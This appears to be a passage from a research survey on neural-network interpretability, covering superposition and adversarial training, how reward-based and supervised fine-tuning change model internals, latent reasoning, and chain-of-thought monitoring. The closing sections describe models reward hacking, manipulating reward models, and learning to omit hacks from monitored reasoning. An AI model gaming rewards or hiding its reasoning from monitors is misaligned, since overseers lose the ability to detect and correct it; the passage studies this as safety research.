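The evidence is weaker in real image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues compressed the last layer of a ten-class vision transformer to two dimensions. The overlaps between class directions predicted how an attack would affect the classes it was not aimed at, with a correlation of 0.89, but the classifier was only 59% accurate. With ten dimensions, accuracy rose to 89% and the correlation fell to 0.16. In classifiers without a bottleneck, stronger weight decay reduced the number of dimensions the classifier effectively used and raised the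 correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. A penalty that simplifies a representation in this way may therefore create more interference for attacks to exploit. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial vulnerability, but do not claim it is necessary.

### Whether adversarial training reduces superposition

If interference helps attackers, adversarial training should push a network to store fewer features or keep them further apart. Gorton and Lewis tested this in toy models that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstruct them. Making the features rarer generally increased superposition and, with it, vulnerability, though vulnerability dipped when the features formed pairs that pointed in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced both superposition and vulnerability. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, cautions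 that a formula for attacks does not by itself show that superposition causes them.

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) proposes that robust models drop fragile features and so have fewer to store. In a toy dataset, Elimadi multiplied 30 features by 6 and the other 70 by 0.2. The adversarially trained models dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity, while the ordinary models kept every feature at two of those levels. The design makes this result likely, because the attack could change an input by a total of roughly 1 or more, far more than a weak feature's maximum value of 0.2.

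Because the features in a real network can't be counted directly, Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on ResNet18 image classifiers and used the reconstruction error as a proxy for superposition. At the same number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the more robust classifiers more accurately. Attacks also activated more features than ordinary images. In the last group of layers, a PGD attack raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351, but a one-step attack raised it only to 128.

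Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, used a different measure and found that adversarial training can also increase the number of features. They take each autoencoder feature's share pᵢ of the total activation and calculate

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ).

F counts features but gives little weight to those that hardly contribute. Four features with equal shares give F = 4, while shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give F = 2.6.

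Adversarial training raised the feature count F to as much as twice its original value on two-class image tasks, but lowered it by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. Small networks tended to lose features and wide ones to gain them. In a ResNet-18, the early layers lost up to half their features, while the count in the deep layers rose up to fourfold. Bereska and colleagues suggest that a network with spare capacity adds features for defence, while one without it has to discard some.

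The two ResNet studies used different images and measures, so they do not directly contradict each other. Both also depend on how well the autoencoders recover the features. But if adversarial training sometimes adds features, having fewer features cannot be the general reason robust networks look more readable. Bereska and colleagues suggest that richer features closer to human concepts may replace the invisible patterns, a change their measure could not detect.

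### A test in a language model

Most of this research concerns images. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) tested whether the gain extends to GPT-2 Small and whether it includes smaller circuits. Elimadi trained copies of the same pretrained model on the same billion tokens of web text, one normally and the others adversarially. Because tokens are discrete, the attack changed the embedding vectors instead. For the main robust model, it changed them by up to 10% of their average length, and half of the loss came from attacked text and half from unaltered text.

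The training made the model more robust. A ten-step attack raised the ordinary copy's loss by 1.64 and the robust copy's by 0.36. A sparse autoencoder reconstructed the robust copy's activations with 2.65% less error than the ordinary copy's. The two copies' circuits were compared on sentences such as "When Anna and Tom left the office, Tom gave the keys to", where the model should name Anna. Both copies were right more than 99% of the time, but the robust copy had 26% fewer active autoencoder features on this task.

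To find circuits, Elimadi ranked the 32,491 connections between attention heads and feed-forward blocks by their estimated effect. The highest-ranked connections kept their normal values, and the others took their values from a prompt with the names swapped. The table gives the first tested number of connections that preserved a given share of the model's preference for the right name:

| Preference preserved | 70% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
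|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary copy | 512 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| Robust copy | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

The robust copy had fewer active features, but its circuit was smaller only at test thresholds of 90% or higher. At 95%, it needed an eighth as many connections. The three other adversarially trained copies that passed Elimadi's checks showed a difference in the same direction, as did a pair trained on different web text.

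The eightfold figure is somewhat unreliable because adding connections did not always preserve more of the preference. The robust copy preserved 97% of it with 2,000 connections but only 92% with 4,000, compared with 90% for the ordinary copy at 4,000. The effects of connections outside the circuit can also cancel one another, as in the circuit searches that Drori criticised.

The robust copy was worse than the ordinary copy at another task, completing a range of years with a later year. It scored 0.44 and the ordinary copy scored 0.67, where the score is the probability of valid years minus that of invalid ones. The more robust copies scored even lower. Elimadi therefore did not use this task to compare circuits, which leaves one matched task in one model of 124 million parameters. The attacks also changed embeddings in ways that no typed text could reproduce, so the results do not establish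 robustness to real prompts.

### Natural features and understood computation

A natural-looking input gradient shows which parts of an image would change the network's answer if altered, but not how the network combines them. Similarly, the circuit in Elimadi's robust copy is smaller than the ordinary copy's, but a list of 2,000 connections between heads and blocks does not show what algorithm they carry out.

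Understanding a network does not make it robust either. The weights of Stevinson and colleagues' small networks are simple enough that researchers can calculate the best attack in advance, and the attack still works. Researchers likewise used the bracket-counting circuit to predict which lists the model would fail on. Such knowledge can suggest a repair, though. When Stevinson and colleagues kept one class's direction perpendicular to all the others during training, attacks between the remaining classes no longer used that class's inputs.

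## How reward-based and supervised training change a network's internals

Adversarial training still gives the network the right answer for every input, whereas reward-based training only scores answers the network produced itself. This difference might affect how a network organises what it learns, but the effect is hard to test in large models because models trained differently rarely behave alike. The cleanest comparison uses very small networks with identical outputs, but one of its two training processes is selection by people, which is only loosely related to the policy gradient.

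### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares pairs of networks that draw the same image. Each network takes a pixel's horizontal and vertical position and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Running the network on every pixel produces a complete record of its behaviour as a picture. The researchers could also display each hidden neuron's activations as a picture.

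One network in each pair came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. A visitor saw 15 images and picked one or more as parents of the next generation. An evolutionary algorithm then altered the parents' networks. It could change weights, add neurons and connections, and choose each neuron's nonlinear function. Nobody set a target image, and visitors chose whichever images interested them.

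The other network learned by gradient descent to copy the finished image. It had the same layers and nonlinear functions as the bred network but started from random weights, and the training data gave the right colour for every pixel.

The main example is a picture of a nearly symmetrical skull. In the bred network, left–right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and separate neurons correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the copy, the hidden layers are fragmented, and the two halves of the picture match only at the output.

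Kumar and colleagues then changed one weight at a time and redrew the image. In the bred network, changing one weight opened and closed the mouth, and changing another made the skull wink. In the copy, changing a single weight distorted the skull and usually broke its symmetry. The researchers chose the most favorable examples for both networks and also published the complete set.

They call the copy's organisation a fractured entangled representation. A representation is fractured if the network stores one concept in several disconnected places, for example if unrelated weights draw the left and right eye sockets. It is entangled if things that should vary separately affect each other, for example if neurons that change a person's hair colour also change the foliage in the background. The ideal is a unified factored representation, which has a single mechanism for each regularity and keeps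 independent regularities separate.

In the copying network, rotating the hidden layer was enough to make two simple units look mixed. Kumar and colleagues think a rotation is unlikely to explain the disorder in the copy of the skull. The copy still looked disordered when they viewed its activations along the directions of greatest variation. Moving all the weights together in random directions also produced meaningful variations of the bred skull but not of the copy.

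### What else differs between the skulls

Comparing the skulls shows that networks with identical outputs can be organised very differently inside, but it does not show that the learning signal caused the difference. The bred network grew from simpler ones by small additions, and somebody had to find each intermediate image interesting, whereas the copy started from random weights and had to fit the finished image. Breeding may also favour networks in which single changes have orderly effects, because visitors would have nothing to pick if all of a network's offspring were shapeless. The weight test would then measure a property that selection had directly favoured.

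Kumar and colleagues expect evolutionary algorithms, like gradient descent, to produce fractured representations when they pursue a single fixed target. They leave open whether gradient descent could avoid such representations by searching for novelty. On this view, the fixed target matters more than the choice between gradient descent and evolution. Reward-based training of a language model also uses gradient descent and usually pursues a fixed score, so the skull results give little reason to expect less fractured representations from it.

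The networks are also tiny, and each draws a single image. Kumar and colleagues offer a hint that language models have the same problem. They report that GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but answered 10 instead of 9 each time for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. The model's arithmetic therefore depended on the objects, but these trials don't reveal how it did the addition. The researchers acknowledge that such errors can disappear in larger models, but argue that the fracture could remain.

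### Forgetting in small networks

A unified representation may help a network keep what it has learned. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, illustrate this with the function y = |x|, which a small network can compute as

y = k × (ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)),

with k = 1. Suppose further training shows the network only positive inputs and asks for a slope of 1.2. If training changes only k, both sides of the V become steeper, and training back to a slope of 1 restores both. In an entangled network, fitting the right side changes weights that the left side also uses. Those weights do not have to return to their old values when the right side does, so the left side can deteriorate with every cycle.

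Lehman and Stanley ran such cycles on this function and on images, and unified networks forgot substantially less than ones trained from scratch. The design favours the unified networks, because the researchers chose changes that fitted those networks' organisation. A large enough change of slope could still break the symmetry, because gradient descent also changes the weights inside the brackets.

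In the same study, a new network trained with an extra loss to reproduce a unified network's internal representation also forgot less. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) proposes learning a more general loss of this kind from the regular patterns in Picbreeder neurons. If such losses work, the weakness comes less from gradient descent than from an objective that covers only the outputs.

The simulations by Portes, Schmid and Murray come closer to comparing learning signals, but the traces they found depended on a supervised rule less exact than backpropagation. A trace in the activity also does not show which network would be easier to understand.

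### How much a language model changes

Three claims about reward-based training are independent, though discussions of language models often merge them: that it changes a model less than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does, that the resulting model generalises better to other tasks, and that the resulting model is easier to interpret. For example, a model that hardly changes stays about as hard to interpret as it was before.

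In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the same model on the same 47,000 maths problems to test how much each method changes a model. One copy imitated correct worked solutions by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. The other wrote its own solutions, and its reward depended on whether the final answer was right. They did this with Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B, and repeated the comparison of the models' internals with Llama 3.1 8B.

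They compared the models with crosscoders. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder (SAE) that reads the activations of two or more models on the same text and describes them all with one set of features. For each feature it learns one vector per model, which it adds to that model's reconstruction when the feature is active. If the two vectors have sizes d(before) and d(after), the ratio

d(after) / (d(before) + d(after))

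shows which model the feature belongs to. Two vectors of equal size give 0.5, which means the models share the feature. Sizes of 1 before training and 4 after it give 0.8, so the feature belongs mostly to the trained model.

Most features were close to 0.5 after either kind of training. SFT also produced a substantial number above 0.8 and some close to 0, so it added many new features and largely dropped some old ones. Reward-based training produced few features at either extreme. A crosscoder trained on all three models at once showed the same contrast.

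Shi and colleagues also tracked the 50 most distinctive features through training. Under SFT, many of the same features stayed on the list from early on, while under reward-based training the list changed almost completely between checkpoints until near the end. This result is less secure because each checkpoint had its own crosscoder, and the researchers note that features from separately trained crosscoders are not directly comparable.

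In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by training a single SAE on activations from the original model and all its checkpoints, so each feature corresponds to the same direction throughout. Their main model is Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with 13 checkpoints over 600 steps of training on maths problems. The SAE has 12,288 features, with 32 active at a time.

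The model changed gradually. About ten features accounted for most of the change in average activation, and the largest change in layer 27 of 28 was more than four times the largest in layer 6. The features that grew stronger responded to arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks, the start of a new reasoning step and the symbols around formulas. Those that grew weaker responded more to the objects and units in a problem and to connecting text. Features selected because they rose with the reward were also mostly related to formatting. The strongest features in models with 3 and 7 billion parameters belonged to similar groups.

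The SAE left about 52% of the variance in the activations unexplained, so a larger change could have occurred outside its features. The study shows that reward-based training can change a model little, but it has no SFT model for comparison, so it doesn't show whether SFT would have changed the model more.

### Which attention heads stay in the circuit

The claim that reward-based training preserves more of a model also applies to circuits. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions. To find the attention heads involved, they used pairs of prompts that differ in a detail such as the molecule in a chemistry question. For each head h, they replaced the activation with

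(1 − m) × a(original prompt) + m × a(changed prompt),

and trained the values of m to produce the changed prompt's answer with as few replaced heads as possible. The heads with m close to 1 form the circuit.

| Model | Heads in the circuit | Share of all heads | Share of the original circuit kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 297 | 51.6% | 100% |
| SFT | about 265 | 46.0% | 52% |
| Reward-based | about 296 | 51.4% | 68% |

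The percentages in the last column partly reflect the size of the circuits. A random 296 of the model's 576 heads would include about 51% of the original circuit on average, and a random 265 would include 46%. The reward-trained model is therefore about 17 percentage points above chance and the SFT model about 6. It would also help to know how much two searches of the same unchanged model agree, since Drori found that different random starting points could lead to circuits that followed different rules.

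The training order also complicates the result because, according to the method description, the reward-based run starts from the SFT model, not the original. Its higher overlap would then mean that reward-based training restored part of the original circuit after SFT had disturbed it. Rojas Nunez and colleagues do find some recovery during the reward-based run. The share of original heads rose from 69.8% after the first pass through the data to 72.5% after the second, while for SFT it fell from 63.5% to 59.0%.

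Although the reward-trained model's heads had changed less than the SFT model's, its predictions had moved further from the original model's, as measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This conflicts with an account by Shenfeld and colleagues that Rojas Nunez and colleagues set out to test, in which reward-based training causes less forgetting because the model's outputs stay closer to their starting point.

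### Forgetting and performance on other tasks

Shi and colleagues tested their models on maths and on multiple-choice questions about other subjects. The table shows accuracy in per cent on one maths benchmark and on the two others with the largest differences:

| Model | MATH500 | CommonsenseQA | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, original | 26.0 | 20.1 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, SFT | 68.4 | 19.6 | 51.8 |
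| Qwen3-4B, reward-based | 77.0 | 50.5 | 89.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 40.0 | 77.6 | 86.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SFT | 69.2 | 30.1 | 79.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reward-based | 71.4 | 76.1 | 90.7 |

On three further benchmarks, the reward-trained models led by 1.4 to 6.4 points. These results support the claim that reward-based training damages other abilities less in this setup, but whether it creates new ones is less clear. CommonsenseQA questions have five options, so the original Qwen3-4B was guessing or failing to handle the question format. Training on maths problems is unlikely to have taught the model common sense, and it may just have learned to select an answer properly.

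To explain the gains, Shi and colleagues looked at questions that the original model got wrong and the reward-trained model got right. They found 50 features in Qwen3-4B and 16 in Qwen2.5-7B that were more active in the reward-trained model on these questions in all five subjects. Setting these features to zero in the reward-trained models made 14% to 46% of the correct answers wrong. Setting them to a high value in the original models corrected 12.5% to 55.6% of the wrong answers.

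These tests are weaker than they appear. On the selected questions, the original model starts at 0% and the reward-trained model at 100%, so any disturbance can only raise the first score and lower the second. On LogiQA, a four-option logic test that the researchers had not used to select the features, the gain was 23–24%, while random guessing would get 25% of the questions right. The study includes no comparison with randomly chosen features strengthened by the same amount, which would show how much of the effect is specific to the selected features.

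Using two measures of accuracy, Du and colleagues separated better reasoning from better presentation. Their reward required a correct answer in a particular format. The strict score therefore counts only correct answers in that format, while the lenient score ignores the format. They also added the directions of the strengthened features to the original model's activations, without changing any weights:

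| Model | Strict score | Lenient score | Used the format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Original with added directions | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After reward-based training | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

Most of the increase in the strict score came from the format, and the added directions reproduced it, while random directions did not. The lenient score hardly changed, and its differences were well within statistical uncertainty.

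In a separate comparison, adding a few worked examples to the prompt raised the original model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 39.6% to 74.8%. The reward-trained model reached 76.0% without examples. On the harder MATH-500 problems, examples raised the original model's accuracy only from 36.0% to 45.2%, while reward-based training raised it to 61.4%.

The reward-trained models may also have become more reliable at finding solutions that the original models could already find some of the time. Du and colleagues collected 29 GSM8K problems that the original Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose the most likely next token, but that the trained model got right. The original model solved all 29 at least once when given 64 randomly sampled attempts per problem. Its single attempts succeeded 23.5% of the time, which is too often for these solutions to be rare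 lucky guesses.

Longer training improved the reasoning. After 2,000 more steps at a constant learning rate, the lenient score rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, and nearly all answers used the required format. One set of features also seems to matter for arithmetic. Removing these features from the reward-trained model lowered lenient accuracy on GSM8K from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a set of formatting features changed it by less than one point. But forcing the arithmetic features to a high level in the original model recovered only about 6 of the roughly 34 points that reward-based training had added in that comparison. Strengthening a feature is therefore not always enough to reproduce the computation it belongs to.

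Rojas Nunez and colleagues also say that SFT caused more forgetting, but they give no scores for the retained abilities. Their results are only weak evidence of a link between circuits and forgetting, since the study covers just two training methods on one model.

### Whether the trained models are easier to read

None of the four studies directly tests whether reward-based training makes a model more interpretable. The most relevant measurements suggest that it may spread a computation more widely.

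*Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared four language models of about 7 billion parameters before and after further training. Three received reward-based training. The fourth received Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer the better of two answers, using answers that are collected in advance or refreshed only occasionally.

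The researchers treated each attention layer and feed-forward layer as a node. An edge is the contribution O of one node to the input H of a later one. They estimated its importance as

−(∇L · O),

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to H. This approximates how much the loss would rise if the edge disappeared. They calculated the loss on the opening part of each model's own solution to maths problems that both versions had solved, with solutions of similar length. The table gives the GSM8K results for the longest text that fitted in memory:

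| Model and further training | Average importance (× 10⁻⁴) | Entropy | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math, reward-based | 5.76 → 6.52 | 0.137 → 0.323 | 402 → 249 |
| Mistral, reward-based | 3.01 → 3.60 | 0.169 → 0.266 | 316 → 218 |
| Distilled Qwen, reward-based | 6.71 → 7.72 | 0.160 → 0.264 | 766 → 560 |
| Qwen2.5, DPO | 4.94 → 4.90 | 0.114 → 0.128 | 781 → 673 |

Entropy is higher when the importance values are more varied, and kurtosis is higher when a few edges are far more important than the rest. After reward-based training, the edges mattered more on average and their importance was less concentrated, though some results for very short texts showed the opposite. Zhang and colleagues describe the change as greater redundancy and flexibility, which they think may help the models generalise.

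Redundancy usually makes a network harder to understand. When importance is spread across more edges, a circuit with a fixed number of edges tends to capture less of what the model does. Zhang and colleagues did not extract circuits, so this consequence is likely but untested in their work. It does not suggest that reward-based training simplifies a model.

The attention heads in the science-question experiment showed a similar pattern. SFT led to a slightly smaller circuit, with a cluster of heads that were each highly necessary and could recover much of the behaviour on their own. After reward-based training, importance was spread more evenly across the heads, much as in the original model. If interpretability means a small circuit of specialised parts, the SFT model is slightly more interpretable here, although both circuits include roughly half of all the heads.

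Du and colleagues found the change easy to interpret because it involved a few features with simple descriptions, but the rest of the model was no clearer than before. The share of variance that their SAE failed to explain rose slightly during training, from 52.1% to 53.9%.

### Whether the reward explains the differences

Reward-trained and SFT models usually differ in more than the update rule. Shi and colleagues trained both models on the same problems and describe the training sets as identical, but the text differed. The SFT model imitated text written by another model, while the reward-trained model learned from text it generated itself.

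The source of the training text could by itself explain why SFT changed more features. A supervised update raises a token's logit with strength 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives the token. Suppose the model gives 0.9 to one continuation and 0.05 to another, and the larger model's solution uses the second. Training on that solution raises the second continuation's logit with strength 0.95, while training on the model's own most likely continuation would have a strength of only 0.1. A model's own text consists mostly of tokens to which it already gives high probability, so training on it tends to require smaller changes, with or without a reward.

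Shi and colleagues also used a learning rate 50 times higher for SFT (5 × 10⁻⁵) than for reward-based training (1 × 10⁻⁶). The reward-based run seems to have made about twice as many updates, because it split each batch in two. With an optimiser such as AdamW, which largely cancels out the scale of the gradients, the SFT model's weights could still have moved roughly 25 times as far in total. Moving the weights less would by itself tend to preserve more of the original features.

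Zhang and colleagues argue that sampling from the model's own outputs is the decisive factor. They cite the weaker changes under DPO, but only one model was trained with DPO, and its earlier training also differed from that of the others. They have no models that continued with SFT for the same number of steps, so further training of any kind could explain some of the changes. For example, in the vision model that Zhang pruned, further training alone accounted for most of the decline in neuron selectivity.

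A smaller experiment also varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random the sampled text is. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was trained on GSM8K problems at two temperatures. At 0.6, the edges became more important and more varied, and accuracy reached 51.2%. At 1.0, the internal changes were weaker, and accuracy stalled at about 36.5%. The experiment links the internal changes to successful learning, but it cannot show what happens when a model doesn't sample its own outputs, because the model did so in both runs. The results also complicate the idea that more varied text produces more varied internal activity, since the higher temperature made the text more varied but had a smaller effect on the network.

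Two controls would help separate these explanations. Running SFT on the larger model's solutions with much smaller updates would test the effect of update size. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, in which a model imitates only its own correct answers, would keep the model's own text but remove the negative updates for wrong answers. If a model trained this way preserved as many features and heads as a reward-trained one, learning from its own text would be a better explanation than the policy gradient. None of the four studies includes either control.

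## Reasoning in words and reasoning in vectors

The reward-trained models in the last section solved maths problems by writing a chain of thought, the reasoning text that comes before an answer. A model can instead pass its intermediate results forward as activation vectors, a method known as latent reasoning or "neuralese". Backpropagation can train every step of latent reasoning, whereas it can't train the choice of words in a written chain. The drawback is that people can't read the vectors as they would read text.

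### Why sampled words block backpropagation

At each step of a written chain, the model converts its last hidden vector into a probability for every token. It picks one token at random according to these probabilities, and that token's embedding becomes the next input. Suppose the model gives "plus" a probability of 0.60 and "minus" 0.40. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks "plus" if the number is below 0.60. If it draws 0.3, a small change in the weights that raises the probability to 0.61 leaves the choice unchanged, and the next step receives the same embedding. The derivative through the choice is therefore zero, except at the point where the choice flips, where it is undefined.

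Gradients can still reach the chain by another route, because the answer's tokens attend to activations at the chain's positions. But these gradients contain no information about how the answer would have changed if the model had written different words. Reward-based training gets this information by trying different chains.

Let z be a chain, y a known good answer, and J the average log-probability of that answer over the chains the model writes (leaving out the question, which stays fixed):

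J = E_z[log p(y | z)] = Σ p(z) log p(y | z).

Both factors in the sum depend on the weights, so the product rule gives

∇J = Σ ∇p(z) log p(y | z) + Σ p(z) ∇ log p(y | z).

As in the derivation of the policy gradient, ∇p(z) equals p(z) ∇ log p(z). Both sums then become averages over sampled chains:

∇J = E_z[log p(y | z) ∇ log p(z)] + E_z[∇ log p(y | z)].

The left-hand average is the policy-gradient term, which scores each chain by the log-probability of the good answer given that chain. The right-hand average is the supervised term, which is ordinary fine-tuning on the answer with the chain held fixed.

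Suppose the model writes chains A and B equally often and gives the good answer a probability of 0.9 after A and 0.1 after B. The scores are −0.11 and −2.30, and their average, −1.20, is the baseline. Relative to it, A gets +1.10 and B gets −1.10, so the policy-gradient term makes A more likely. The supervised term raises the answer's logit with strength 0.1 after A and 0.9 after B. It therefore acts mostly after B, where it teaches the model to give the good answer even though the reasoning doesn't support it. Enough of this training would make the answer independent of the chain.

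Latent reasoning needs no sampling. If each thought is a vector h that the model computes from the one before, the loss L on the answer is a smooth function of all the thoughts. For a chain of K thoughts, the chain rule gives

∂L/∂h₁ = ∂L/∂h_K × ∂h_K/∂h_{K−1} × … × ∂h₂/∂h₁.

This gives a separate derivative for every coordinate of every thought, whereas a written chain gets a single score for the whole text.

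### Coconut

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced a system called Coconut, short for Chain of Continuous Thought. They built it on GPT-2. It answers a question as follows:

1. The model reads the question and then a marker that opens latent mode.
2. It runs through all its layers and produces a hidden vector at the last position. An ordinary model would use this vector to choose a token. Coconut feeds the vector itself back in as the next input embedding.
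3. It repeats this a fixed number of times, six for maths problems.
4. A closing marker ends latent mode, and the model writes its answer in ordinary tokens.

Coconut's training starts with complete written solutions. The next stage replaces the first reasoning step with one or two continuous thoughts, the stage after that replaces the first two steps, and so on until no written steps remain. The loss covers only the remaining text, so a thought has to help predict what comes next but doesn't have to encode the step it replaced. Training with n thoughts takes n + 1 sequential forward passes, which makes it hard to parallelise.

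The table shows accuracy on the GSM8K maths problems and on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles in which the model has to find a path through made-up facts such as "every grimpus is a rorpus":

| Method | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Answer only, no reasoning | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Same stages of training, but no thoughts | 21.6% | 95.5% |
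| Coconut trained only on questions and answers | 14.4% | 76.1% |

Coconut also used far fewer tokens than written reasoning, 8 instead of 25 on GSM8K and 14 instead of 49 on ProsQA. But the continuous thoughts contributed little to its high score on ProsQA, since a model trained in the same stages without them scored almost as well. They clearly helped on GSM8K, but Coconut still scored 9 points below written reasoning on that benchmark. When trained only on questions and answers, Coconut did no better than a model that didn't reason at all, so both gains also depended on the staged training.

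### Later systems

CODI, a 2025 system, also learns from written reasoning, but without the stages. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes it as training a model that reasons in vectors to give the correct answer and, at specific reasoning steps, to match the hidden states of a model that reasons in words. Existing latent reasoning methods typically use only around 10 latent tokens, according to *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026).

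*Latent Thought Flow* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports higher accuracy than written reasoning. In this system, each thought is partly random and the number of thoughts can vary. A reward for good answers and little computation determines how often the model should take each path. If the reward gives one path three times the weight of another, the model learns to take it three times as often, whereas a system that only maximised reward would always take the better one. The paper also reports 9.5% higher accuracy and 27.2% shorter reasoning, on average, than strong latent-reasoning systems. Its use of a reward shows that latent reasoning can be combined with reward-based training.

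"Soft" thinking is one compromise between words and vectors. The next input is an average of token embeddings weighted by the tokens' probabilities, such as 0.6 times the embedding of "plus" and 0.4 times that of "minus". This average changes smoothly with the weights, so gradients can pass through it. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) mentions work that trains soft tokens with rewards, but argues that a model can get the efficiency of latent reasoning while using only discrete tokens.

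### Whether good examples can replace a grader

People concerned with alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their developers intend, usually consider latent reasoning dangerous because nobody can read it. According to a 2026 argument, it could also help alignment because it would let developers train reasoning without a grader.

The argument concerns tasks that no program can grade exactly, such as writing a funny joke, as opposed to tasks like coding, where unit tests can check the answer. To train a model to write jokes using a written chain of thought, developers would normally collect human ratings of jokes, train a reward model to predict them, and reward the language model according to the predictions. The language model can then earn extra reward from any answer that the reward model overrates, such as one containing instructions that manipulate the reward model.

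With latent reasoning, where the model reasons in vectors, developers could collect good jokes instead. Training would raise the probability of those jokes by backpropagating through all the reasoning. The model would have no grader to deceive, because nobody would rate its own answers. People would only have to supply good answers, which they may be able to do even when they can't reliably spot deceptive ones.

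The proposal has limits that its advocates accept. Rewards can train a model far beyond human ability, because people can often check work they could not do themselves, and learning from examples partly gives up this advantage. Agents that use tools would still need rewards for their actions, although backpropagation could train the reasoning between actions.

One reply is that written reasoning doesn't need a grader either. The objective J uses only known good answers, and the score in its policy-gradient term is the model's own log-probability for such an answer. Developers could therefore train a written chain on the same jokes with the same objective. Backpropagation through vectors would then produce a safer model only if it tended to find different solutions, and the argument includes no evidence that it does. The remaining advantage of backpropagation would be efficiency, since a single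 score per written chain is a sparse signal. Critics dispute even this, and suggest that backpropagation may reduce the computation needed but not the number of examples.

Long chains are also difficult to train because the formula for ∂L/∂h₁ multiplies one factor for every step. If each step shrinks the gradient to 0.9 of its size, 35% remains after 10 steps but less than 0.003% after 100. If each step enlarges it by a factor of 1.1, it grows about 14,000-fold over 100 steps. Older recurrent networks had the same problem, known as vanishing and exploding gradients. Rescaling the gradient at each step can help, as can architectures designed to preserve it, but current systems use short chains, which provide little evidence about the problem.

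A single example is also a poor target when many answers would be good. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 equally good story ideas and the training data contains one of them at random. If the reasoning settles on one idea and gives it a probability of 0.9, that idea will usually differ from the one in the data, and the average loss is 9.2. If the reasoning leaves all 1,000 ideas equally likely, the loss is 6.9. Training therefore discourages the model from choosing an idea and improving it, which is what reasoning about a story should do. The same problem affects a written chain trained on J. A grader that gives every good story a high score avoids this problem.

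Coconut failed to produce useful reasoning when trained on questions and answers alone. That run is close to a small test of the proposal, because the only signal was a good answer and the gradient could pass through every thought. The result suggests that a differentiable path is not enough by itself, although GPT-2 is tiny by current standards and maths problems are not the kind of task the proposal is meant for.

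The most common objection to latent reasoning is that it removes readable intermediate steps. How much interpretability is lost depends on how well a written chain of thought reflects the model's computation.

### What a written chain reveals

An ordinary transformer processes each token through a fixed number of layers. A result from a late layer can return to an early layer only if the model writes a token and reads it back, so a calculation with more sequential steps than the layers can handle has to pass through the text. A model can do shorter calculations internally and then write a justification that played no part in producing the answer.

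*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, calls written reasoning a unique opportunity for oversight but warns that monitors will miss some misbehaviour. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used one language model to check the chains of thought of another, OpenAI's o3-mini, for reward hacking in coding tasks. Reading the chains could be far more effective than looking only at actions and outputs, even when the monitor was the weaker GPT-4o.

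The effect of reward-based training on readability depends on what the reward covers. Suppose two chains of thought lead to the same hack, but only one mentions it. If the reward depends only on whether the final code passes its tests, both chains score 1, so the reward favours neither. If a monitor subtracts 1 whenever a chain mentions a hack, the chain that mentions it scores 0 and the other still scores 1, so training favours omitting the hack from the chain even though the behaviour is the same.

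OpenAI tries to avoid this by not supervising the chain. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) explains that the company hid its first reasoning model's chains from users largely to protect the chains from such pressure. But an outcome-only reward doesn't make a chain readable, because the policy gradient reinforces whatever text leads to high scores, whether or not that text is clear or complete. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) lists four threats to monitorability: drift away from legible English, direct optimisation pressure, indirect effects of optimisation, and a shift to latent reasoning.

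### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that a monitor is less able to infer facts about Astra's behaviour.

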